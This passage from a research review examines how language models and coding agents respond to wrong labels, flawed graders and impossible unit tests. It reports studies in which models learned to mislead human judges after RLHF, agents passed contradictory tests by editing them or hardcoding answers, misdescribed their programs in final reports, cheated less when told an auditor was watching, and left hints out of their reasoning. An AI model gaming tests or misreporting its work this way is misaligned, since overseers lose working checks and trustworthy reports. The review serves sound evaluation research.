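The way the pictures were selected probably exaggerates the difference. ResNet-50 flagged the suspect ImageNet labels, and the corrected label was the one it had predicted. This favours models that classify pictures much as ResNet-50 does, and ResNet-18 is a smaller version of the same design. NASNet may have fallen partly because it differs from ResNet-50, not only because it is large. The flagged pictures also account for only a small part of the labelling problems. Experts found problems with 16% of the labels in a sample of pictures that ResNet-50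 had not flagged.

### Training for human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured human overseers' mistakes directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then uses it as the grader. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and did not know whether the model had written it before or after RLHF.

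| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | Wrong outputs people accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest software tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

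After training, the models' answers and programs were hardly more correct than before. On the story questions, the models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually check for.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and described serious faults in a post for ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. Wen and colleagues replied that this was deliberate, because people who are short of time can't check a long text either.

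Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story settings with a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but left text missing as before, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

The original experiment still shows that people accepted more wrong outputs from these models after training. But for the story questions, it mostly shows what happens when neither the model nor the grader has enough information to find the correct answer. It is poor evidence that ordinary training for human approval would have the same effect.

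### Does a larger model copy more or less?

Larger models copied label errors less than smaller ones did in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, but more in those by Northcutt and colleagues. One likely reason is that the language models in the Burns experiments had already learned a good deal about their subjects in pretraining, and fine-tuning on the overseer's labels only had to bring that knowledge out. Northcutt's ImageNet models had learned what a tiger looks like largely from the same collection of labels that contained the errors, such as tigers labeled as cheetahs.

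The mistakes also differed. A small language model's mistakes come from its limited ability and may follow no rule that a larger model can easily learn. When people confuse similar animals, their mistakes are based on how the animals look, which a large image model is well suited to learning.

Experiments that changed these factors support this explanation. When Burns and colleagues put the overseer's opinion in the question, its mistakes became easier to predict, and the student copied them more even though its own knowledge hadn't changed. When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories, the model and the reward model could find the right answer, and training improved accuracy, not only the reward. Model size probably affects both factors. A larger model usually knows more about the subject, which helps it correct mistakes, but it can also predict the overseer better, which helps it copy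 them.

### Plants and natural mistakes on the same model

Three studies have compared planted and natural mistakes on the same model, and in all three the natural mistakes came from a model or an automatic grader. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for human overseers.

Burns and colleagues also tested the small overseer's own mistakes in the experiment from the third section, at the same error rate as the random errors and the errors on long questions. The result fell between the other two, with students often improving at first and only later starting to copy the mistakes. Planting errors on long questions would therefore have exaggerated how much students copy the overseer's real mistakes, and planting them at random would have understated it.

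*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning, using the same set of model responses throughout. It measured how closely the training update from a faulty reward would follow the update from a correct one. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative score means training would push the model the wrong way. With 20% of the verdicts flipped at random, the score was 1.01. It was 0.29 when 20% were flipped by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct, and −0.13 when the same rule flipped 31%.

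A real reward model scored 0.98 on the same responses. It favoured some kinds of answer on every question, but much less strongly than the planted rule did. The mistakes in the majority votes from the first section behaved more like random ones. A tester who planted the length rule would have overestimated the harm from either grader.

Yue and Vance report the closest match between planted and natural mistakes. Models trained with a grader that only copied one judge's rejections onto the training questions refused the same kinds of question as models trained with the judge itself. In the experiment with twelve verdicts on capitals of former states, models generally refused more when more rejections were planted, and the same trend held for real judges. Models lost no more than 12% of the capitals they had known when the judge rejected at most two of the twelve answers, and 28–98% when it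 rejected seven or more.

These ranges are wide, so the planted verdicts predicted which judges would do damage more accurately than they predicted how much. The relation also held beyond capitals. Yue and Vance looked at right answers that one judge rejected and another accepted, and compared the models trained with each judge. In 43 of 44 pairs of judges, the model whose judge rejected these answers refused more of them on new questions.

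For human overseers, the nearest evidence is the programming task in the study by Wen and colleagues. The researchers first watched people check programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. They then built a grader that accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. After training with this grader, the model's wrong programs fooled real people more often by exploiting the weaknesses in checking that people shared with the grader, although the shortened problems and a tight limit on program length may have contributed.

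### What a plant has to share with a real mistake

Planted labels that match a real overseer's wrong answers may still affect a model differently from the overseer's real mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted errors in worked multiplication problems to teach models to correct their own reasoning. The planted errors covered nearly all the mistakes the models naturally made. In 70% of the solutions from one model, the planting procedure gave the model's exact error a probability above 15%. Training on the planted errors still failed to teach the models to correct their own mistakes. However, this experiment concerned errors in a model's own reasoning, not errors in an overseer's labels.

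Where the mistakes fall matters at least as much. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* divides human labelling errors into parts that come from the item, the labeller and the circumstances of the labelling. To imitate a tired labeller who misreads long documents, a tester should therefore put errors on long documents, but only about as often as the labeller makes them. Mislabelling every long document would create a pattern that is easier to learn than most natural ones, so the test would probably overstate how much a model would repeat the labeller's real mistakes.

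Matching the difficulty of overseers' real mistakes is harder. Testers prefer to plant errors on questions the model can answer reliably, but overseers make many of their mistakes on difficult questions, where the model may also be unsure and so more likely to adopt the wrong label. A model that keeps its answer despite every wrong label on easy questions could still copy its overseer on hard ones. Testers can also plant some errors on questions the model usually but not always answers correctly, and report those results separately.

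If an overseer's mistakes depend on what the model writes, the planted errors have to as well. A wrong entry in an answer key stays the same whatever the model writes, but the people in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers as the arguments for them became more convincing. To imitate that, a tester has to plant a fault in how the grader judges answers, such as accepting any program that passes two easy tests.

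Methods for detecting planted faults may fail for the same reason. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The method had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared. It did no better than chance on their own models, which had no planted trigger to detect and, on the story questions, often lacked the information needed to identify a wrong answer.

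For some judgements, a tester can't be sure what counts as a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that people's inconsistent answers in two human-feedback datasets leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. A tester could plant the opposite verdict, but couldn't be as sure it was wrong as they could with a label that names the wrong capital city.

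Where right answers exist, the tester can use the overseer's real mistakes instead of inventing new ones. Experts would check a random sample of the overseer's labels, correct a random half of the mistakes they found, and leave the rest in the training data. Comparing the model's answers on the two halves would measure how often it memorises the overseer's mistakes. To measure what carries over to new questions, the tester would have to correct randomly chosen categories of mistake in full and train several models. Experts can only correct mistakes they recognise, so the method leaves out questions that they and the overseer get wrong in the same way.

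## What do models do when the tests or answer key they face are wrong?

Planting a wrong label in an evaluation can test an already trained model if the model can find out what the grader will accept. Programming suits this method because the grader is often a file of unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare the result with an expected value. Coding agents (language models that can open and edit files and run programs) can often read that file while they work.

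### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests for programming tasks so that no program could both pass them and follow the task's written specification. The specification stands in for the truth, and the altered test is the planted wrong label. In the main experiments, they instructed agents to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to edit the tests. An agent that passes has therefore broken its instructions, either by writing a program to fit the wrong test or by tampering with the test. Zhong and colleagues call the share of altered tasks that an agent passes its cheating rate.

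Each task has two altered versions. The one-off version changes the expected value in a single test. For example, one task asks for a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct count is two (12 and 18), but the altered test expects three. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different expected value, so a function might have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. An agent can pass a one-off task by making an exception for one input, but to pass a conflicting task it has to interfere with the testing in some way.

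The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench supplied 103 hard programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench supplied 349 repairs to real open-source software, which can require changes to many files. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the official solution and on the unrepaired software, and discarded the alteration if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no official solutions, so models may have passed a few of its altered tests without cheating.

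GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting ones, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models passed far fewer of the contest problems. GPT-5 passed three of the 103 one-off versions, or 2.9%.

More capable models generally cheated more often, although the two newer Claude models cheated less often than Sonnet 3.7. Agents also cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form, so inability to do the work honestly doesn't explain the results. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand the software well to find a shortcut. A low cheating rate on hard tasks may therefore show only that the agent couldn't find a way to pass.

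### Wording, access and a way out

Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting contest problems. In the loosest, they asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. In the second, they left out the request to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the problems with either set. In the third, they asked the agent to look for flawed tests and said that a correct program mattered more than passing them. In the strictest, which they used in the main experiments, they told the agent to stop at a flawed test, explain the flaw and not shape the program to pass. With those instructions, o3 passed 33% of the problems and GPT-5 passed 1%, down from as many as 92%. The wording did not significantly affect performance on the original problems.

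The instructions mattered less on SWE-bench, where looser ones raised GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Cheating rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same instructions.

Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, as expected if agents were following tests they could read. Most of the remaining passes came from programs flexible enough to handle unexpected tests. But agents did worse on the original tasks when they couldn't see the tests. Giving them read-only access restored their performance on those tasks and prevented them from editing the tests, which helped most with Opus 4.1 because it usually cheated by editing. Read-only access didn't stop agents from working around the tests in their own code.

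Agents also cheated more when they could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed. Allowing this raised the average pass rate across all models from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones.

The strict instructions told agents to stop at a flawed test, but the set-up kept returning failed submissions for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues therefore let agents end the run at once by submitting a phrase asking for human intervention. With this option, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original tasks fell relatively little.

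### Newer models

Some later models cheat less, but the improvement is uneven. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% without that prompt and 37.5% with it.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven newer models on 20 small tasks, such as recognising palindromes or converting Roman numerals. Each task had four tests that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it. The models had to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but the instructions also stated that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model did each task six times, with prompts that varied in how much pressure they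 applied and whether they mentioned a human auditor.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Cheating runs in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

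Nearly all the cheating consisted of changing the program to satisfy the wrong test. Only Qwen and DeepSeek edited the test file, in 27 runs between them. The two Claude models reported the contradiction in 238 of their 240 runs.

The zeros for Claude come from only 20 simple tasks, and Claude models have scored above zero elsewhere. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of altered contest problems from ImpossibleBench, while Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%.

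Asking the models about shortcuts would not have predicted these results. In 200 written dilemmas about taking shortcuts at work, GPT-5.6 and Kimi never chose the shortcut, and Gemini chose it twice. The dilemmas differed from the coding tasks, but a model's stated attitude to shortcuts is a poor substitute for giving it a wrong test and seeing what it does.

### Tests that are wrong by accident

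Real test files contain mistakes that nobody planted. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems without altering any expected values. It found nine of them ambiguous, either because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or because some tests contradicted the problem statement. The agents could read and edit most of the tests.

Agents often wrote the expected answers to particular tests into their programs when the problem was ambiguous, but rarely otherwise. GPT-5 did this on four of the nine ambiguous problems and one of the other 145. Claude Sonnet 4 did it on three of the nine and three of the 145, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of the nine and none of the 145.

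With a comparable set-up, GPT-5 passed around 0% of ImpossibleBench's altered contest problems and Sonnet 4 around 5%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to write in an answer that is valid but not their own than one that is wrong. If so, planted errors would underestimate how often models do this when tests are merely too narrow. Nine problems are too few to establish this, since four out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 73%. The instructions in the two studies also differed.

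When the tests are mostly right, a pass doesn't show that an agent cheated, so Gabor and colleagues needed other ways to detect cheating. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests, without telling the agents. A program that only handles the visible tests should fail some of the hidden ones. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven had cheated and three used a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general, but four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts by Sonnet 4 passed all the tests, including the hidden ones.

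Language models did better as judges of the submitted code. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission by the OpenAI and Anthropic agents and missed no known case. But people mainly reviewed submissions that an automatic check had flagged, so they may have missed some cases. On the nine ambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged two submissions and missed two cases, though Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of these errors debatable.

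Planted errors allow a stricter check of judge models, because every pass on a wrong test is a known violation. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, judges that read the full record of each run caught 86–89% of these passes on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. EvilGenie's strong results may therefore depend on its programs being short and easy to inspect.

Gabor and colleagues also found agents that hardcoded answers to some tests but still failed others. A cheating rate that counts only passing solutions would miss these attempts.

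### Could following the test be obedience?

When a test conflicts with a description, an agent might reasonably conclude that the test shows what the user wants. Programmers write tests partly to record how software should behave, and descriptions go out of date. On this view, an agent that follows the test is doing what it was asked to do, and calling it a cheat blames it for the tester's contradictory instructions.

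The objection is convincing where the instructions don't say whether the specification or the tests take priority. ImpossibleBench's loosest prompt asked agents to satisfy both, which was impossible, so the high cheating rates under that prompt reveal little about dishonesty. Ozer and Nti's original instructions also didn't say which took priority. They later added guidance that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that the agent should leave such a test failing and explain the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further runs. In the matching original runs, the five models that cheated had done so 88% of the time. Ozer and Nti conclude that the original rates show how each model resolves a conflict that the operator didn't anticipate.

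But their guidance also said that reporting a conflict was acceptable. The agent could therefore expect the grader to accept a report, so a grader-tracking model would have reported the conflict too. The option of asking for human intervention has the same weakness. It shows that a model can object when allowed to, which is useful to anyone deploying it, but not what the model would do if objecting meant failing.

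In a clearer experiment, the agent is told to follow the specification over the tests but is still scored by the tests. ImpossibleBench's strict prompt comes close to this, and GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with it. Obedience doesn't explain those passes well, because the instructions had already established which source to follow, and tests that require two different results for the same input can't describe behaviour that a user wants.

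Some agents may still have misunderstood the task. In one SWE-bench task, Opus 4.1 had to make a database tool use new names for two settings instead of outdated ones. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when both were present. Opus 4.1 wrote the code that way and justified it as keeping the tool compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an honest misreading or an excuse, and the judge model accepted the explanation.

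An agent that believes the test reflects what the user wants has little reason to conceal the conflict between the test and the specification. Ozer and Nti had two judge models read the reasoning and final reports from all 467 cheating runs, and counted only the findings both agreed on. In its reasoning, the agent recognised the conflict in 97% of runs and described its approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating in 34%. In its final report, it explained the conflict clearly in only 30% of runs, and in 22% it said the program followed the specification when it didn't. Kimi usually explained what it had done, which fits the obedience account fairly well. Gemini never explained the conflict clearly and misdescribed its program in 64 of 120 runs.

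Kimi also cheated less when the prompt said that a human auditor would review every file change. Its cheating fell from 57 of 60 runs (95%) to 26 of 60 (43%). GPT-5.6's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75%, while the other three models that cheated barely changed. A model that believed it was doing what the user wanted should have had no reason to act differently for an auditor, although the notice may also have suggested that the rules mattered more than the tests.

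Gabor and colleagues also object that many passes in ImpossibleBench came from agents that corrected the wrong test. This breaks the instruction not to edit the tests, but it is arguably what a good programmer would do. In one example, Sonnet 3.7 reversed a false check to match the correct behaviour and added a comment explaining why, so it disobeyed its instructions without adopting the wrong answer.

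On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 more often worked around the tests in their own programs. The cheating rate counts both, which affects the comparison between models. To find out whether an agent abandoned the right answer, a tester can run its final program on the original, correct tests. If the program passes them, it is right, whatever the agent did to the test file. If it fails the original version of the altered test, the agent probably changed it to fit the wrong value.

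### An answer key drawn at random

A coding agent can read the altered tests. A model answering a published set of questions normally can't see the answer key, but it may have trained on it. To detect such training, *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2025) proposes rewriting each question so that it has several correct answers, then publishing only one of them, chosen at random.

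In one of their examples, the model must calculate 3 times 6 and add a number chosen at random from 1, 5, 10 and 15. The answers 19, 23, 28 and 33 are all correct, but the key might list only 23. Publishing that answer doesn't reveal that 3 times 6 is 18, since 23 could equally be 22 plus 1 or 13 plus 10. If the benchmark's creators don't mind revealing the true answers, they can instead ask the model to follow its answer with "apple" or "orange", chosen at random.

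Suppose a question has *k* correct answers and the key lists each with probability 1/*k*. A model that has never seen the key gives the first correct answer with probability *q*₁, the second with probability *q*₂, and so on. Its chance of matching the key is

*q*₁ × 1/*k* + *q*₂ × 1/*k* + … + *q*ₖ × 1/*k* = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₖ) ÷ *k* ≤ 1/*k*,

because the probabilities of its correct answers can't add up to more than 1. A preference for one of the options doesn't help the model, since the draw doesn't depend on what it prefers. The expected accuracy of an honest model therefore has a ceiling of 1/*k*, which is 50% with two correct answers and 25% with four. Testers usually have to estimate how often an honest model will match a planted wrong answer, but here the random draw fixes the upper limit.

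An honest model can still exceed the ceiling by luck, so Ishida and colleagues use a binomial test. If a model answers *N* questions perfectly without having seen the key, its number of matches follows a binomial distribution with mean *N*/*k*. The standard error of its accuracy is

√((1/*k*) × (1 − 1/*k*) ÷ *N*).

With *k* = 2 and 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. A model that agrees with the key on 56% of the questions is 6 points above the 50% ceiling, or about 3.8 standard errors. An honest model would match the key at least that often about once in 12,000 attempts. For a false alarm rate just under 5%, the tester would set the threshold at 527 matches.

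The test is less sensitive to weaker models. Suppose a model has memorised the key for a share *m* of the questions and can solve a share *a* of the rest. Its expected accuracy is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *a* ÷ *k*.

With two correct answers per question, the ceiling for a model that hasn't memorised any of the key is 50%. A model that can solve every question reaches 56% after memorising 12% of the key, but one that can solve only 60% of the questions has to memorise about 29% to reach 50%. A score below the ceiling therefore doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen the answers.

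Giving each question more correct answers makes the test more sensitive. With four, the same weaker model reaches the new ceiling of 25% after memorising about 12% of the key. But this also brings the scores of models that haven't memorised the key closer together. Two models that solve 80% and 90% of the original questions would score 40% and 45% with two correct answers, and 20% and 22.5% with four. Ishida and colleagues also note that lower ceilings tend to reveal contamination after fewer passes through the leaked data, but that very low ones make it hard to track improvements in ability.

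They tested the method by continuing to train models on benchmarks with randomised keys, in subjects including mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the models memorised the published answers, their accuracy rose above 50%, which the binomial test detected. The test also detected training on translated versions of the benchmarks, more easily when the language was similar to the original.

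A model can also learn a private answer key indirectly if its developers keep submitting versions and choosing the ones that score best. Ishida and colleagues imitated this with a program that repeatedly merged models and selected the highest-scoring results. Accuracy again passed 50%, although developers in such a case would never have seen the answers. Competition organisers could then use the concealed true answers for the final evaluation, without writing a second test.

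*CapBencher* (2026), which presents a later version of the method, reports that the method accurately detects this kind of overfitting across varied benchmarks, models and training methods, and that the modified benchmarks still rank models in the same order. According to its abstract, a score above the ceiling is a strong signal of leaked answers or gaming. The score alone doesn't show whether the developer cheated deliberately or trained on the file by accident.

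The published answer in these benchmarks is arbitrary, not wrong. A model that gives a memorised "23" is still correct, so its score doesn't show whether it would give a false answer to satisfy a grader. Even a model with a strong tendency to do that would stay at the ceiling if it had never seen the key.

A tester could combine the two methods by planting wrong answers in a published key that also contains randomised questions. A model that gives none of the wrong answers may never have learned the key. But if it also scores well above the ceiling on the randomised questions, it has learned at least part of the key, so its right answers to the planted questions are better evidence that it doesn't follow the key when the key is wrong.

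## When a model repeats a wrong label, does it know better?

Suppose a model trained on a faulty key answers "Alexandria" when asked for the capital of Egypt. It may never have known the capital, so its only answer came from the key. Training may have changed its belief, so it now treats Alexandria as the capital whenever the subject comes up. Or it may still know that the capital is Cairo but answer "Alexandria" because it expects the grader to accept that.

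A model that repeats a wrong label is tracking the grader only if it is deferring to the grader. A model that is ignorant or misled still gives the answer it has most reason to think is true. Language models don't keep a list of beliefs that a tester could look up, so researchers say, loosely, that a model believes a claim to the extent that it treats the claim as true across different questions and settings.

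| Evidence | It never knew | Training changed its belief | It knows and defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers before training | wrong or inconsistent | right | right |
| A neutral question afterwards | wrong or inconsistent | the planted answer | the right answer |
| Questions that depend on the fact indirectly | no consistent pattern | fit the planted answer | fit the right answer |
| Written reasoning | a guess or a mistaken argument | an argument for the planted answer | may mention the key, or reach the right answer first |
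| Internal activations | nothing that tracks the truth | the planted answer registers as true | the right answer still registers as true |

A model may be ignorant about Burkina Faso and deferential about Egypt, so the tester has to look at the matches question by question.

### Asking without the grader

Collecting a model's answers before training can rule out ignorance as the reason it repeats a wrong label. If the model reliably answered "Cairo" before training on the answer key, it already had a different answer of its own. When the wrong answer is planted in a prompt, the equivalent check is to ask the same question without it.

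Asking a neutral question afterwards helps to show whether the model's belief has changed or it is only deferring. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, needed neutral questions to collect lies for training lie detectors, since a false statement is a lie only if the model knows it is false. They asked each question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. Then they asked again under pressure, for example by threatening in the system prompt to delete the model if its chess rating rose too high. If the new answer contradicted the recorded belief, they counted it as a possible lie, and a judge model with access to the true answers reviewed it. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models.

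The review changed about 25% of the labels. In the tests of whether models adopt a user's opinion, many of the apparent lies were probably random variation. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time whatever the circumstances. If it is asked twice, it will be right then wrong in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2), and wrong then right equally often. Only an excess of changes towards the suggested answer is evidence that the suggestion had an effect. A tester should therefore ask both versions of a planted question, and both versions of its twin, many times.

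Hopkins and colleagues also point out that the pressure may change what the model believes. A model may hold different beliefs while playing a company's press officer, so its two answers could contradict each other without either being a lie. Planted labels raise a similar difficulty, because a model may have learned to answer "Alexandria" only to questions worded like the ones in the training quiz. A neutral question should therefore differ from the quiz questions in format as well as tone.

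Yue and Vance used a more forceful method on models that had learned to refuse. They blocked the words "I don't know" and found that the models had withheld most of the capitals, not forgotten them. This method can't be used on a model that has learned to give a false answer, because there is no such phrase to block.

### "I keep writing 48"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem from training on which the model wrote down both the right answer and the wrong label. The area of the triangle was 24 cm², but the label was wrong by accident, so answering 48 earned more reward.

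In the published transcript, the model repeatedly works out that the area is 24, writes 48, apologises and corrects itself. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and later that a demon has possessed it. At the end it derives 24 once more but gives 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems whose training label was wrong.

Anthropic's researchers then examined the model's internals with an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the features that contributed to it. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers can associate with a concept. The graph traced the answer "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. For one token of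 the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem with 48 as the standard answer. Anthropic takes the evidence from this transcript as support for the view that the model had memorised the wrong answer. Another feature, associated with admitting to slips such as typing errors, was active in many of the thrashing transcripts.

The model kept deriving 24 in this transcript, so neither ignorance nor a changed belief can explain its wrong answer. Deference to a grader doesn't fit well either, because the published excerpt doesn't mention a grader and the model seems to be trying to write 24. It looks more like the memorising model from the third section, producing a stored answer even when its own reasoning contradicts it. So a model can know the right answer and still give a wrong one without deferring to a grader.

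In its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers and gives the intended answer, but sometimes it returns something empty. Anthropic also revised its explanation to say that wrong labels are not always the cause, because the model thrashed over things like variable names in code. Memorised sequences of any kind may be responsible.

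Thrashing on a planted item is therefore good evidence that the model still knows the right answer, but it is far too rare for a tester to rely on. Most models that know better will probably not thrash.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

When the wrong answer is in the prompt, the tester can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and a category called "grader hacking". The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs, and Young measured how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

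The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency.

Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier used the same six kinds of hint on two models. Young reports that when a hint influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to earn reward, they still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. If the same holds for planted errors in a reward, a model could learn to exploit the errors without ever writing that it does.

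These percentages depend heavily on the classification method. In related work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 runs and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more than they would by chance.

*Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models mentioned a hint far more often when it was an equation they had to work out than when it was a bare answer. A planted entry in an answer key is normally a bare answer, the kind of hint the models mentioned less often.

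Even when a model acknowledges a hint, it can be unclear whether the model deferred to the hint or was persuaded by it. A model that writes "the answer is B, but the key lists C, so I'll choose C" is deferring. One that writes "the professor suggests C, so I should check my reasoning" may have reasonably changed its mind. Both responses count towards the acknowledgement rate. To find deference, a tester has to look for reasoning in which the model reaches the right answer and then gives the wrong one. The coding agents that cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment came close to this, since their reasoning nearly always mentioned the conflict.

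Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is harder still to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful, and gives examples in which the hint changed the reasoning. In one, the model stretched the phrase "electrical path" to mean a physical path that nothing should block, which made the hinted answer look right. The model may have reached its answer through the steps it wrote, but those steps don't show whether the hint persuaded it or whether it was looking for a way to justify the hinted answer.

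Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that the process that writes a model's explanation may have no access to the process that chose its answer. In one of their settings, worked examples in the prompt taught models that a star marked the correct option. When the star then appeared beside a wrong option, models often chose that option and gave a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the star. If the process that wrote the reason had no access to the one that chose the answer, the models were not concealing anything, and asking them about their motives wouldn't help.

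### Wrong examples and the layers that copy them

Before reasoning models existed, researchers were already looking inside models for knowledge that the output contradicted. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied models that simply continue a text. The prompts contained up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as sorting news stories by topic. In some prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so stories about sport might always be labelled "business".

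With 40 wrong examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with 40 right ones. At least some of the errors came from following the wrong examples. On tasks with more than two labels, the model chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied about twice as often as it did without them.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens turns the activations at any layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. Halawi and colleagues found that predictions from the early layers had similar accuracy whether the examples in the prompt were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the accuracies diverged at around layer 13 or 14 on nearly every task. After that, right examples improved the prediction and wrong ones made it worse.

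| GPT-J, average accuracy over 14 tasks | Right examples | Wrong examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Later layers switched off | 64.0% | 47.7% |

Much of the damage came from attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads in later layers copied the labels of similar examples earlier in the prompt. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between prompts with right and wrong examples by 38.9% on average, with almost no effect when the examples were right.

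This suggests that GPT-J first forms something like the answer it would have given unaided and then overwrites it with the pattern in the prompt. But switching off the later layers recovered only about 10 of the 28 points. In two other models, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, it recovered about 3 points and 1 point, little more than the margin of error. A model may also overwrite its answer for reasons other than deference. If every sports story in the prompt is labelled "business", a reader could reasonably conclude that "business" is this task's name for sport and use the word that way.

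### Alice, Bob and the hidden answer

Researchers can look for the right answer in a model's activations more directly by training a probe to tell true statements from false ones. If the probe works, it is a crude version of the direct translator from the first section.

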